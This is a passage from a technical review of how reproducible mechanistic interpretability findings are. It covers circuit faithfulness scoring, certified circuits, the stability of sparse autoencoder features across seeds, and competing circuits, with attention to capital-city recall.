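A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right answer 5.0 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 0.5 points above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 4.0 and 1.5. Averaging the points first gives 2.75 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. In the Mary-and-John circuit, scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

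*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, compared three variants of attribution patching on the Mary-and-John task. All three scored a perfect 1.000 on its patching test, but they scored 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 on its ablation test. The variant with the lowest ablation score found the circuit that overlapped most with the one researchers had originally worked out by hand.

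Some of these differences aren't errors, because the type of ablation partly defines the task. If a researcher tests a capitals circuit on a prompt about France and sets all activations outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to establish that the answer should be a city as well as favour Paris. If the researcher instead replaces those activations with ones from the same prompt about Italy, the circuit only has to favour Paris over Rome. The two tests may therefore require different circuits.

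### What about factual recall?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also contains the closest thing to a robustness test for recall. The researchers tested the circuit that Google DeepMind found in Pythia-2.8b for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0%. This is worse than the 33% expected from guessing, because those values pushed the model towards a wrong sport. Accuracy was much higher when they used average values instead. This doesn't refute the DeepMind team's result, because they only wanted to find where recall takes place, not a complete circuit.

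Nobody seems to have published a bootstrap or overlap study of a factual-recall circuit. At least two papers report circuits for recalling countries' capitals. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) traces them with a new method and judges them by faithfulness. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) finds one by pruning a GPT model and interprets it as support for a two-stage account of recall. It is an open question how many of these circuits' edges would return with a different list of countries.

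The overlap might well be lower for factual recall than for the tasks above. The same mechanism can complete a sentence about Mary and John or any other two names, but each country requires a different fact. If Kenya's capital depends on different edges from Norway's, those edges' scores will vary more from prompt to prompt. But the edges that carry the request for a capital might be very stable.

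Rewording a prompt may also change the circuit. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a memorised fact, including prompts with false capitals. Changing only the phrasing of the question moved the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. With such prompts, the model could recall the real capital under one wording and copy the false one from the prompt under the other. A correct search would then return different edges. Before comparing circuits, a researcher should check that the model gives similar answers to both wordings.

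### Keeping only the edges that win a vote

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee stability instead of measuring it afterwards. Their method works with any search:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the set of prompts. In each copy, delete every prompt with a fixed probability *p*.
2. Run the search on each copy.
3. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a set share of the circuits, for example 90%, and exclude it if it is missing from more than 90%. If neither is the case, abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

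The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone replaces nine of the original prompts. A copy changes only if at least one of the nine survives deletion. With *p* = 0.95, the probability that all nine are deleted is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so at most 37% of the votes can change. An edge with more than 90% of the votes would still have more than 53%, a majority. In general, with a threshold τ, the majority is safe for up to

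*r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p*

changes, rounded down. The calculation also allows for added and removed prompts, and the method includes a correction for the limited number of copies.

Anani and colleagues state their theorem as a guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same, but their proof establishes only that the majority stays the same. An edge that falls from 90% to 53% keeps its majority but no longer reaches the threshold, so a second team running the method on the altered prompts would leave it out.

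In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. The best certified circuit for the Mary and John task used 12.9% of all edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit. For the later-years task, the figures were 1% and 4%. Both certified circuits had perfect accuracy. But 12.9% is about 4,200 edges, and the researchers picked the best threshold and deletion rate for each task. They measured overlap directly only for image models, where certified circuits changed less than ordinary ones when the search used a different kind of picture.

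A strong guarantee requires deleting most of the data. With 100 prompts and a deletion rate of 0.95, each search uses about five prompts. At 0.99, which the researchers used for several results, each search would use one prompt on average, and about 37% of the copies of the data would be empty. The extra computation is less of a problem. If the program stores and reuses each example's score, the whole procedure takes about 2.4 times as long as one search, compared with about 1,000 times as long if it doesn't. Both figures come from an image model.

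The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the settings, so two teams using different metrics could certify different circuits. With prompts about capitals, the vote may also remove too much of the circuit. An edge that matters only for Kenya would appear mainly when the Kenya prompt was kept, so the method would exclude it or abstain. The remaining circuit might show how the model handles a request for a capital, but not how it gets from Kenya to Nairobi.

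## Do sparse autoencoders trained twice find the same features?

The circuits in those tests consisted of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, which are fixed parts of the model. SAE features can vary between training runs, because each run starts from random values. If two SAEs learn different features, a circuit built from the first SAE's features may have no counterpart in the second, even with the same model, prompts and search settings.

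### Matching one SAE to another

To test this, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations and change only the random seed, which determines the starting values. They then have to match features across SAEs, because the numbering is arbitrary. A "France" feature could be number 12 in one SAE and number 9,040 in another.

Most studies compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. The simplest method matches each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE. A stricter method uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair features one-to-one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. A feature usually counts as found again if its similarity to its match is at least 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But the matched directions can still be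 rather different, since a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use such matches to estimate each feature's reappearance probability. Suppose a researcher trains ten SAEs, takes the "France" feature from the first, and finds a match in six of the other nine:

*reappearance probability ≈ 6 / 9 = 0.67*

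Nine further runs give only a rough estimate of the probability that a feature returns, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.88. A feature that returns in all nine runs might still have a true probability of 0.9, since a feature with that probability would return every time in 39% of such sets of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 SAEs for their main experiment.

### How many features return?

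Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared by two SAEs only if it had the same partner when they matched encoder directions as when they matched decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the share was 30%. Training more SAEs increased the number of matches slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

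Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a description of the feature predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using top-k SAEs with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setup. They describe these as two distinct groups with relatively few features in between, but the first pair of figures puts about 38% of features in between, which is a substantial share.

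The features that almost never return also seem to matter less. Removing four times as many of them as of the stable ones from the reconstruction still did little harm to the model's predictions. They mostly respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", whereas published examples of stable features include one for names of languages. A feature for a well-known country may therefore be more likely than average to return, but none of these studies measured this for countries or capitals.

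Two studies of layer 3 of Pythia-70M got very different results. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three top-k SAEs with 8,192 features, and 64% of the features had a match in both other SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained three standard top-k SAEs with 16,384 features, and fewer than 10% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7. On the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose, the share was under 2%.

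Training length may explain part of the gap. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. When they raised the number of features allowed to be active at once from 64 to 256, only 3.4% of all features were stable. A figure such as "30% of features are shared" therefore reflects the particular training setup as much as SAEs in general.

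Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for top-k SAEs trained on language models with suitable design choices. But their measure averages the similarity of matched features, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features return. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% scored 0.5, the average would be 0.80.

### Different features, same subspace

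When a feature fails to return, the second SAE may still cover the same part of the vector space. Suppose three features in one SAE point along

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and three features in another point along

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3.

The directions in each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The highest cosine similarity between the sets is 2/3, so none of the features counts as found again. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace. Removing everything in that subspace from the model's vector therefore gives the same result with either set, while removing a single feature gives a different result depending on which set it comes from.

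Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small. They used the main directions of the unstable features in one SAE to approximate the unstable features in another. This worked nearly as well as using the second SAE's own main directions.

However, this subspace is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace with 65% of the dimensions would capture about 65% of a random vector's squared length, so some of the agreement is expected by chance.

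They also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. The features in the plane returned only about 25% of the time, while the others nearly always did. Squeezing many features into few dimensions is therefore enough to make them unstable, though the researchers don't claim this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Lim and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Pythia-70M, where features with close neighbours in the same SAE were more likely to return than isolated ones.

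### Can training make features more stable?

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2 small, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Almost always return | Almost never return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

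The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs the model's vectors least accurately, so choosing it for stability leaves more of the model's computation in the error nodes.

Jedryszek and Crook tried weight regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the usual SAE loss:

*λ · (sum of squared encoder weights + sum of squared decoder weights)*

In Pythia-70M, the share of features that passed the strict test in all three SAEs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages count only live features, and the penalty had killed about 90% of them. In one regularised SAE, 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still live. If 35% of those are shared, there are about 600 shared features, compared with up to about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features may have only about doubled, while the share rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller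 SAE from the start would achieve much the same, but they didn't test this.

They also report that the steering success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the regularised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed the model's vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is that this method requires training several SAEs to get one.

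More training data helps as well, but good reconstruction comes much sooner than reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. The share of features that matched the reference on the strict test was still low:

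| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, a variant of top-k | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Even these figures may overstate how consistently SAEs trained from different seeds find the same features. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case, in which reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity between SAEs was within 1.5% of that for random dictionaries. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same features.

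### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can have the same decoder direction but be active on different tokens, or at different strengths. Cosine similarity between decoder directions therefore can't establish that matched features do the same thing in the model, which a circuit claim requires.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly, though on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP rather than on language models. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its match from another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

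*error = sum of ‖second change − first change‖² / sum of ‖first change‖²*

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a match whose ablation changed the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass. Each setting had 2,560 pairs, and a match counted as strong if both its encoder and decoder similarities were above 0.7:

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | All pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
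|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

No weak match passed in any of these settings, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In practice, a match therefore needed high similarity to pass, but in one setting about four in ten strong matches still failed.

Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. Each setting had several hundred to two thousand weak matches, and this worked for at most 11 of them. The result makes stable subspaces less reassuring. Even if the second SAE's directions span the right subspace, its features may not be active on the right inputs, so there may be no simple way to translate one SAE's feature into the other's.

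Lim and colleagues provide the nearest evidence for language models. They found that in Pythia-70M, the activations of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens. This is encouraging, but they didn't ablate the features.

### When one concept has several features

A concept can also be spread over several features within one SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes two ways this happens. The milder one is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small SAE becomes several more specific features in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" might split into "algebra" and "geometry", or "capital city" into European and African capitals. The parts are still easy to recognise, but a researcher who ablates only one of them will underestimate the concept's overall effect.

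Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" and "elephant" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the vector for the word "elephant" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both to reconstruct the vector, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along the sum can reconstruct it with an activation of √2, or about 1.4, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The "starts with E" feature then activates on "egg" and "engine" but not on "elephant".

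Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from it. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

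A "capital city" feature could also be inactive at "Paris" if a "Paris" feature had absorbed it. Ablating "capital city" would then leave the model's answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept there. Two SAEs could also have similar "capital city" features that are inactive at different cities, although Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence.

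### What can a study claim about a "capital city" feature?

Suppose a study reports that feature 4,127 represents capital cities and that ablating it stops a model from answering "Paris". Anyone with the same model and the saved SAE can repeat the ablation and get the same result, even if another SAE wouldn't find the feature.

Other claims do depend on individual features. A researcher might claim that the model has a distinct unit for capital cities, that the circuit consists of 12 features, or that feature 4,127 activates a particular later feature. Another SAE might divide the same information differently. To support such claims, the researcher would need to train more SAEs, check that a matching feature appears in them, and show that ablating it has a similar effect.

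A more modest claim is that the model's vector at "is" carries information about capitals and that the answer depends on it. Testing this requires only the subspace spanned by the features related to capitals. The researcher can collect these features in each SAE, remove everything in their subspace from the vector, and compare the effects across SAEs. Removing random subspaces of the same size is a necessary control.

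Many studies use ready-made SAEs, as Deng and colleagues did for capitals and currencies, and this can hide differences between training runs. Two teams that download the same SAE will find the same features, but their agreement doesn't show that a newly trained SAE would contain them. Similarity between SAEs in a public set can be misleading too. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, so features at neighbouring layers may look alike partly because their SAEs had the same starting values.

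## If several circuits fit equally well, what should a replication reproduce?

Two studies can find different circuits because they used different prompts, settings or SAEs. But even with unlimited prompts and a search through every possible circuit, a researcher might find several that pass every test. This is called non-identifiability, where the evidence isn't enough to single out one explanation. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its parameters.

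### Eighty-five perfect circuits

The clearest demonstration uses networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), some of whom later ran the bootstrap experiments, trained a network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried to explain it in two ways.

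The first way starts with the location. They ran every possible part of the network with the rest deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

A neuron from another of their networks shows how this can happen. Its activation is highest when neither input is on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are. It fits two different logic gates, depending on the cut-off above which a researcher counts it as active. With a high cut-off, it is active only when neither input is on, as in a NOR gate. With a lower cut-off, it is active unless both inputs are on, as in a NAND gate.

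The second way starts with an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each algorithm. They used activation patching to check that changing a neuron's value had exactly the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

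These counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations. In the network with the ambiguous neuron, four formulas passed the second test, but all four are versions of "A or B, but not both", rewritten with negations or a redundant step. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two neurons could represent "A or B".

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so the toy results don't show whether to expect more explanations or fewer.

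*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that across several tasks and search methods, circuits in language models could overlap very little and still all be faithful, sparse and complete. The paper still treats these circuits as causally relevant, and objects only to calling any of them the model's one mechanism for a task.

### Why more prompts wouldn't help

Adding prompts reduces sampling noise but doesn't resolve non-identifiability. In the earlier example with four edges, edge A had by far the highest score, and B came just ahead of C. Suppose B and C are two routes that do the same job, so a circuit containing A needs only one of them. With a million prompts, the averages would settle and every search would return A and B. The bootstrap overlap would be 1.00, yet A and C would reproduce the model's answers just as well.

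A circuit that turns up in every search is therefore stable, but not necessarily unique. To test whether it is unique, the researcher has to look for another circuit that fits equally well, for instance by repeating the search with B blocked. Hochman and colleagues did something similar when they searched for a second path to the same fact.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

People who want a unique explanation argue that if a network computes XOR in one way, the claim that it does so in another way is false, however well it fits the tests. The argument still holds when a model has two redundant ways of recalling that Paris is the capital of France, because the correct explanation then includes both, and each small circuit is only part of it. An auditor who has to certify that a model can no longer give out a dangerous fact needs this fuller explanation.

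It's less clear how to get a unique explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help much. It didn't single out one explanation in the toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover the whole network, with a justification for whatever it leaves out. But they allow that uniqueness may not be achievable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

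The pragmatic alternative is to require only that an explanation let us predict and control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that ended roughly this way. Makelov and co-authors warned in 2023 that some interventions may work by activating pathways that are normally inactive, and so misrepresent the usual mechanism. Wu and co-authors replied that the explanations from their own method were still useful for prediction and control. An engineer who wants the model to say "Rome" instead of "Paris" may be able to use either of two circuits.

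How useful a circuit is depends on what it is used for. Two circuits can make the same predictions on every tested prompt but differ on a new one. A circuit that captures one route to the answer may be enough to steer the model, but removing the answer requires disabling every route. A pragmatist therefore has to specify in advance which predictions and what kind of control a replication should reproduce.

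Another view is that replications should look for the same function rather than the same exact edges. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters, and finds that they implement the same capability in different ways. It draws a comparison with vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, which can all see but use different families of proteins to do so, which means no single protein is the one for vision. The paper concludes that researchers should study the class of solutions instead of looking for "the circuit".

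This view is attractive because it would make many failed replications harmless. But almost any two circuits that give the right answer have the same function in some sense, so the view is easy to abuse and needs a test for shared function that two such circuits could fail.

### Different edges, same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer such a test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model has to copy from a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" is followed by "D". The letters stand for unrelated words, which the researchers grouped into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, plus a mixed control group. They tested five Pythia models and searched for a circuit three times for each model and word group, using new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

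The search removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a set amount. The researchers then compared the circuits in two ways. One was the usual Jaccard overlap. For the other, they took the edges that appeared in all five groups as a shared core, added the edges found only in one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other groups:

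*transfer = average gain on the other groups / gain on the band's own words*

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared fewer than half their edges. But the edges that seemed specific to one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges added only 1 point. Edges found in at least three of the five groups recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy alone in every model except the smallest, which was already poor at the task.

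To check whether the test would detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it had memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. In these six, circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21 on average, and transfer between them was about zero. The test can therefore distinguish copying from recall, at least in models built to separate them, but it might miss subtler differences in an ordinary language model.

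The claim that the copying circuits are interchangeable needs qualification. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with the more common words scored only 72% on the rarer words, while circuits found with those rarer words scored 80% and 86% on their own frequency bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of edges in the rare-word circuits. That's plausible, but a researcher who had only the smaller circuit would still be missing part of what the model uses to copy rarer words.

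Another of their tests provides limited evidence about the mechanism. They copied the vector at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time. But they report this result for the layer where copying worked best, which in several models was the last layer or close to it. By then the vector may already contain the answer, so two quite different mechanisms could pass the test.

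Good transfer also doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism, despite the paper's title. If the model had two independent ways of copying, and each worked for all words, a circuit for either would transfer well. The shared edges are better evidence of a common mechanism, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out several independent pathways.

The scoring method also matters to anyone repeating the test. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. The shared core in Pythia-1.4B was 85 percentage points more accurate when scored this way than when the researchers kept only its own connections. With all outgoing connections kept, two circuits could seem to do the same job because the evaluation had restored the same missing connections to both.

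### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale, whose study varied the settings of a search in GPT-2 small, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On the Mary-and-John task, two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether a prompt was answered correctly or not. Some agreement is inevitable, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

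Suppose two circuits each get 80% of prompts right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of prompts and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06. If they fail on exactly the same prompts, κ is 1. Mahale's circuits had a κ of 0.015, so one circuit's failures barely helped predict another's. Mahale takes this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, since circuits that do the same job should be interchangeable.

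However, Bayat Makou and colleagues also report κ in an appendix. In all but the smallest model, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. But κ was near zero for circuits from the same band and only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, so by Mahale's standard their circuits would hardly count as interchangeable either. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from how each defines function. A circuit transfers well if it works on other inputs, but κ is high only when two circuits fail on the same inputs, so two circuits can both transfer well and still have a low κ.

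There are also real differences between the studies:

- **Quality of the circuits.** A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts. If they only had to choose between two names, that is close to guessing, and guesses don't correlate. Bayat Makou and colleagues set their threshold so that the circuits kept most of the model's accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mahale's κ stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were right 95% of the time.
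- **What varied.** Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed. Mahale varied the method too, and different types of ablation set a circuit different tasks.
- **The task.** Copying a repeated sequence may depend on one dominant mechanism more than choosing between Mary and John does.

A near-zero κ could also be an artifact of sampling, because repeated runs in both studies used new prompts. If the calculation paired two circuits' results on different prompts, κ would be near zero automatically. This would also explain the odd finding that circuits from the same band had less in common than circuits from different bands, since the same-band circuits came from separate samples. A replication could settle this by running every circuit on one fixed list of prompts.

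With a fixed list, the researcher could also compare two circuits better by checking whether each gives the full model's answers, including its wrong ones, rather than only whether each circuit is correct. If the model outputs "Sydney" when prompted for Australia's capital, a circuit that outputs "Canberra" is more accurate than the model but a worse account of it.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

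Each competing circuit so far has been a candidate for doing a task alone. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a similar ambiguity with ablation. They studied Mamba, a type of language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens as a transformer does. A gate controls how strongly each new token changes that summary, and it responds especially strongly to boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line.

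In the largest Mamba-2 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, about 5% of the heads responded specifically to the start of a text. Ablating them made the model much worse at predicting the next few tokens, and did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. Ablating a second set, chosen only for having the strongest activations, did at least as much damage, though the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, an overlap of 0.03. A smaller Mamba-2 model showed the same pattern. Without the second set, the first result would normally be enough to call the first set the circuit for handling the start of a text.

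This differs from the redundancy in the XOR network. If the two sets were backups for each other, ablating either one should do little harm. Ablating either did a lot of harm, so they may be parts of one larger mechanism, in which case the two explanations are incomplete but compatible. If a second team found the other set, comparing the two lists would suggest a complete failure to replicate, even though the second finding would not refute the first.

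Jiang and Zhang also found heads that responded to the start of a text much as the first set did but didn't have the same causal effect. Similar activity is therefore a poor substitute for intervention in deciding whether two components do the same job. In the older Mamba-1, where the researchers could intervene on smaller units, a unit's activity was a better guide to its causal effect. The architecture and the size of the units may affect how ambiguous a circuit's location is.

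### What could carry over to another model

Comparisons between models need looser criteria from the start. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 8 in layer 9 to do the same thing in two models, even if they differ only in their random starting values. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which a finding could carry over instead. Applied to capital cities, they might look like this:

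| What carries over | A claim about capitals | Evidence from the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some heads at the final position help turn a country into its capital | Similar steps in several GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B |
| Timing in training | These heads appear after a certain number of training tokens | None |
| Relative position | They lie past the middle of the network | Layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 small, layer 15 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B |
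| Relations between parts | "Texas" features feed the step that produces "Austin" | Similar groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Configuration | The vectors for countries and capitals form the same geometric pattern | No comparison between models |

The evidence for relative position is thin because the two heads came from different tasks and the Haiku and Llama results are only partly independent.

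Trott studied when and where a much simpler component develops, namely heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine versions of each of four small Pythia models, trained from different random starting values. In nearly all of these versions, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier. The heads' positions varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't establish that they have the same function.

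Timing may be less regular for factual recall, because every text trains a model to use the previous token but few texts mention the capital of Guinea-Bissau. A model could develop the heads that respond to a request for a capital at a predictable point in training, but learn each individual fact only once it has seen that fact often enough.

The same distinction complicates a transfer test for capitals. A researcher could copy Bayat Makou and colleagues' design by finding one circuit with well-known countries and another with obscure ones, then testing each on the other group. But each country requires a different fact, so the circuits could transfer poorly even if the model recalls all capitals in the same way. A fairer test would look for the parts that respond to "capital" across countries and the parts that identify a country across different wordings of the question.

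## What happens when other researchers repeat a published study?

Few researchers seem to publish repeats of interpretability studies, and those who do rarely keep everything the same. Some rerun the same experiment with new code. Others look for the same mechanism with a different tool, or try a published method on their own prompts. The more they change, the harder it is to tell why their result differs from the original.

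### Repeats of factual-recall studies

The clearest success is a repeat of causal tracing, the experiment in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject and then restored parts of the model. *pyvene* (2024) describes a software library for intervening on models and uses it to rebuild the experiment on GPT-2 XL in about 20 lines of code. It reports that the resulting plot fully reproduces the main figure in the original paper.

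This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for that figure. But the developers used the same model and settings, so their test is closer to a reproduction than a replication. It also doesn't cover the averages over 1,000 facts in Meng and colleagues' other figures, which matter more for their conclusion about middle-layer MLPs.

A team that tried to reproduce those averages with the bare templates from the CounterFact dataset would be testing different prompts from the original ones. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each template, kept the fact if the right answer came before any other capitalised word, and cut the text off just before the answer. If the model continued "The capital of France is" with "the city of Paris", the prompt became "The capital of France is the city of". The number of facts is also uncertain. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024),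 which revisits the methods of Meng and of Geva and their colleagues, puts it at 1,209 instead of 1,000.

When researchers changed more of the experiment, they reproduced only part of the result. Zhang and Nanda found a weaker peak when they didn't use noise. This bears directly on the original claim because they tested the same model, GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues studied Qwen-based models, so their results bear on whether the claim generalises. GPT-2 XL could work as Meng and colleagues describe even if no Qwen model does.

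### Partial agreement about later years

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats two studies, neither of which is about factual recall. One is Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire used its own code to train these for GPT-2 small. The other is a 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of how the same model, given a sentence with the year a war started, completes it with a later year. They found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

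Goodfire drew an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten most likely next tokens. The researchers then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature directly added to the score of every possible final year. These are five of the features they describe:

| Feature | Contributes when the war starts in | Raises the scores of |
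|---|---|---|
| 425104 | almost any year | years above 60 |
| 461858 | years 6 to 14 | years from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | year 11 only | years around 11 |
| 402486 | years below 27 | years below 27 |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |

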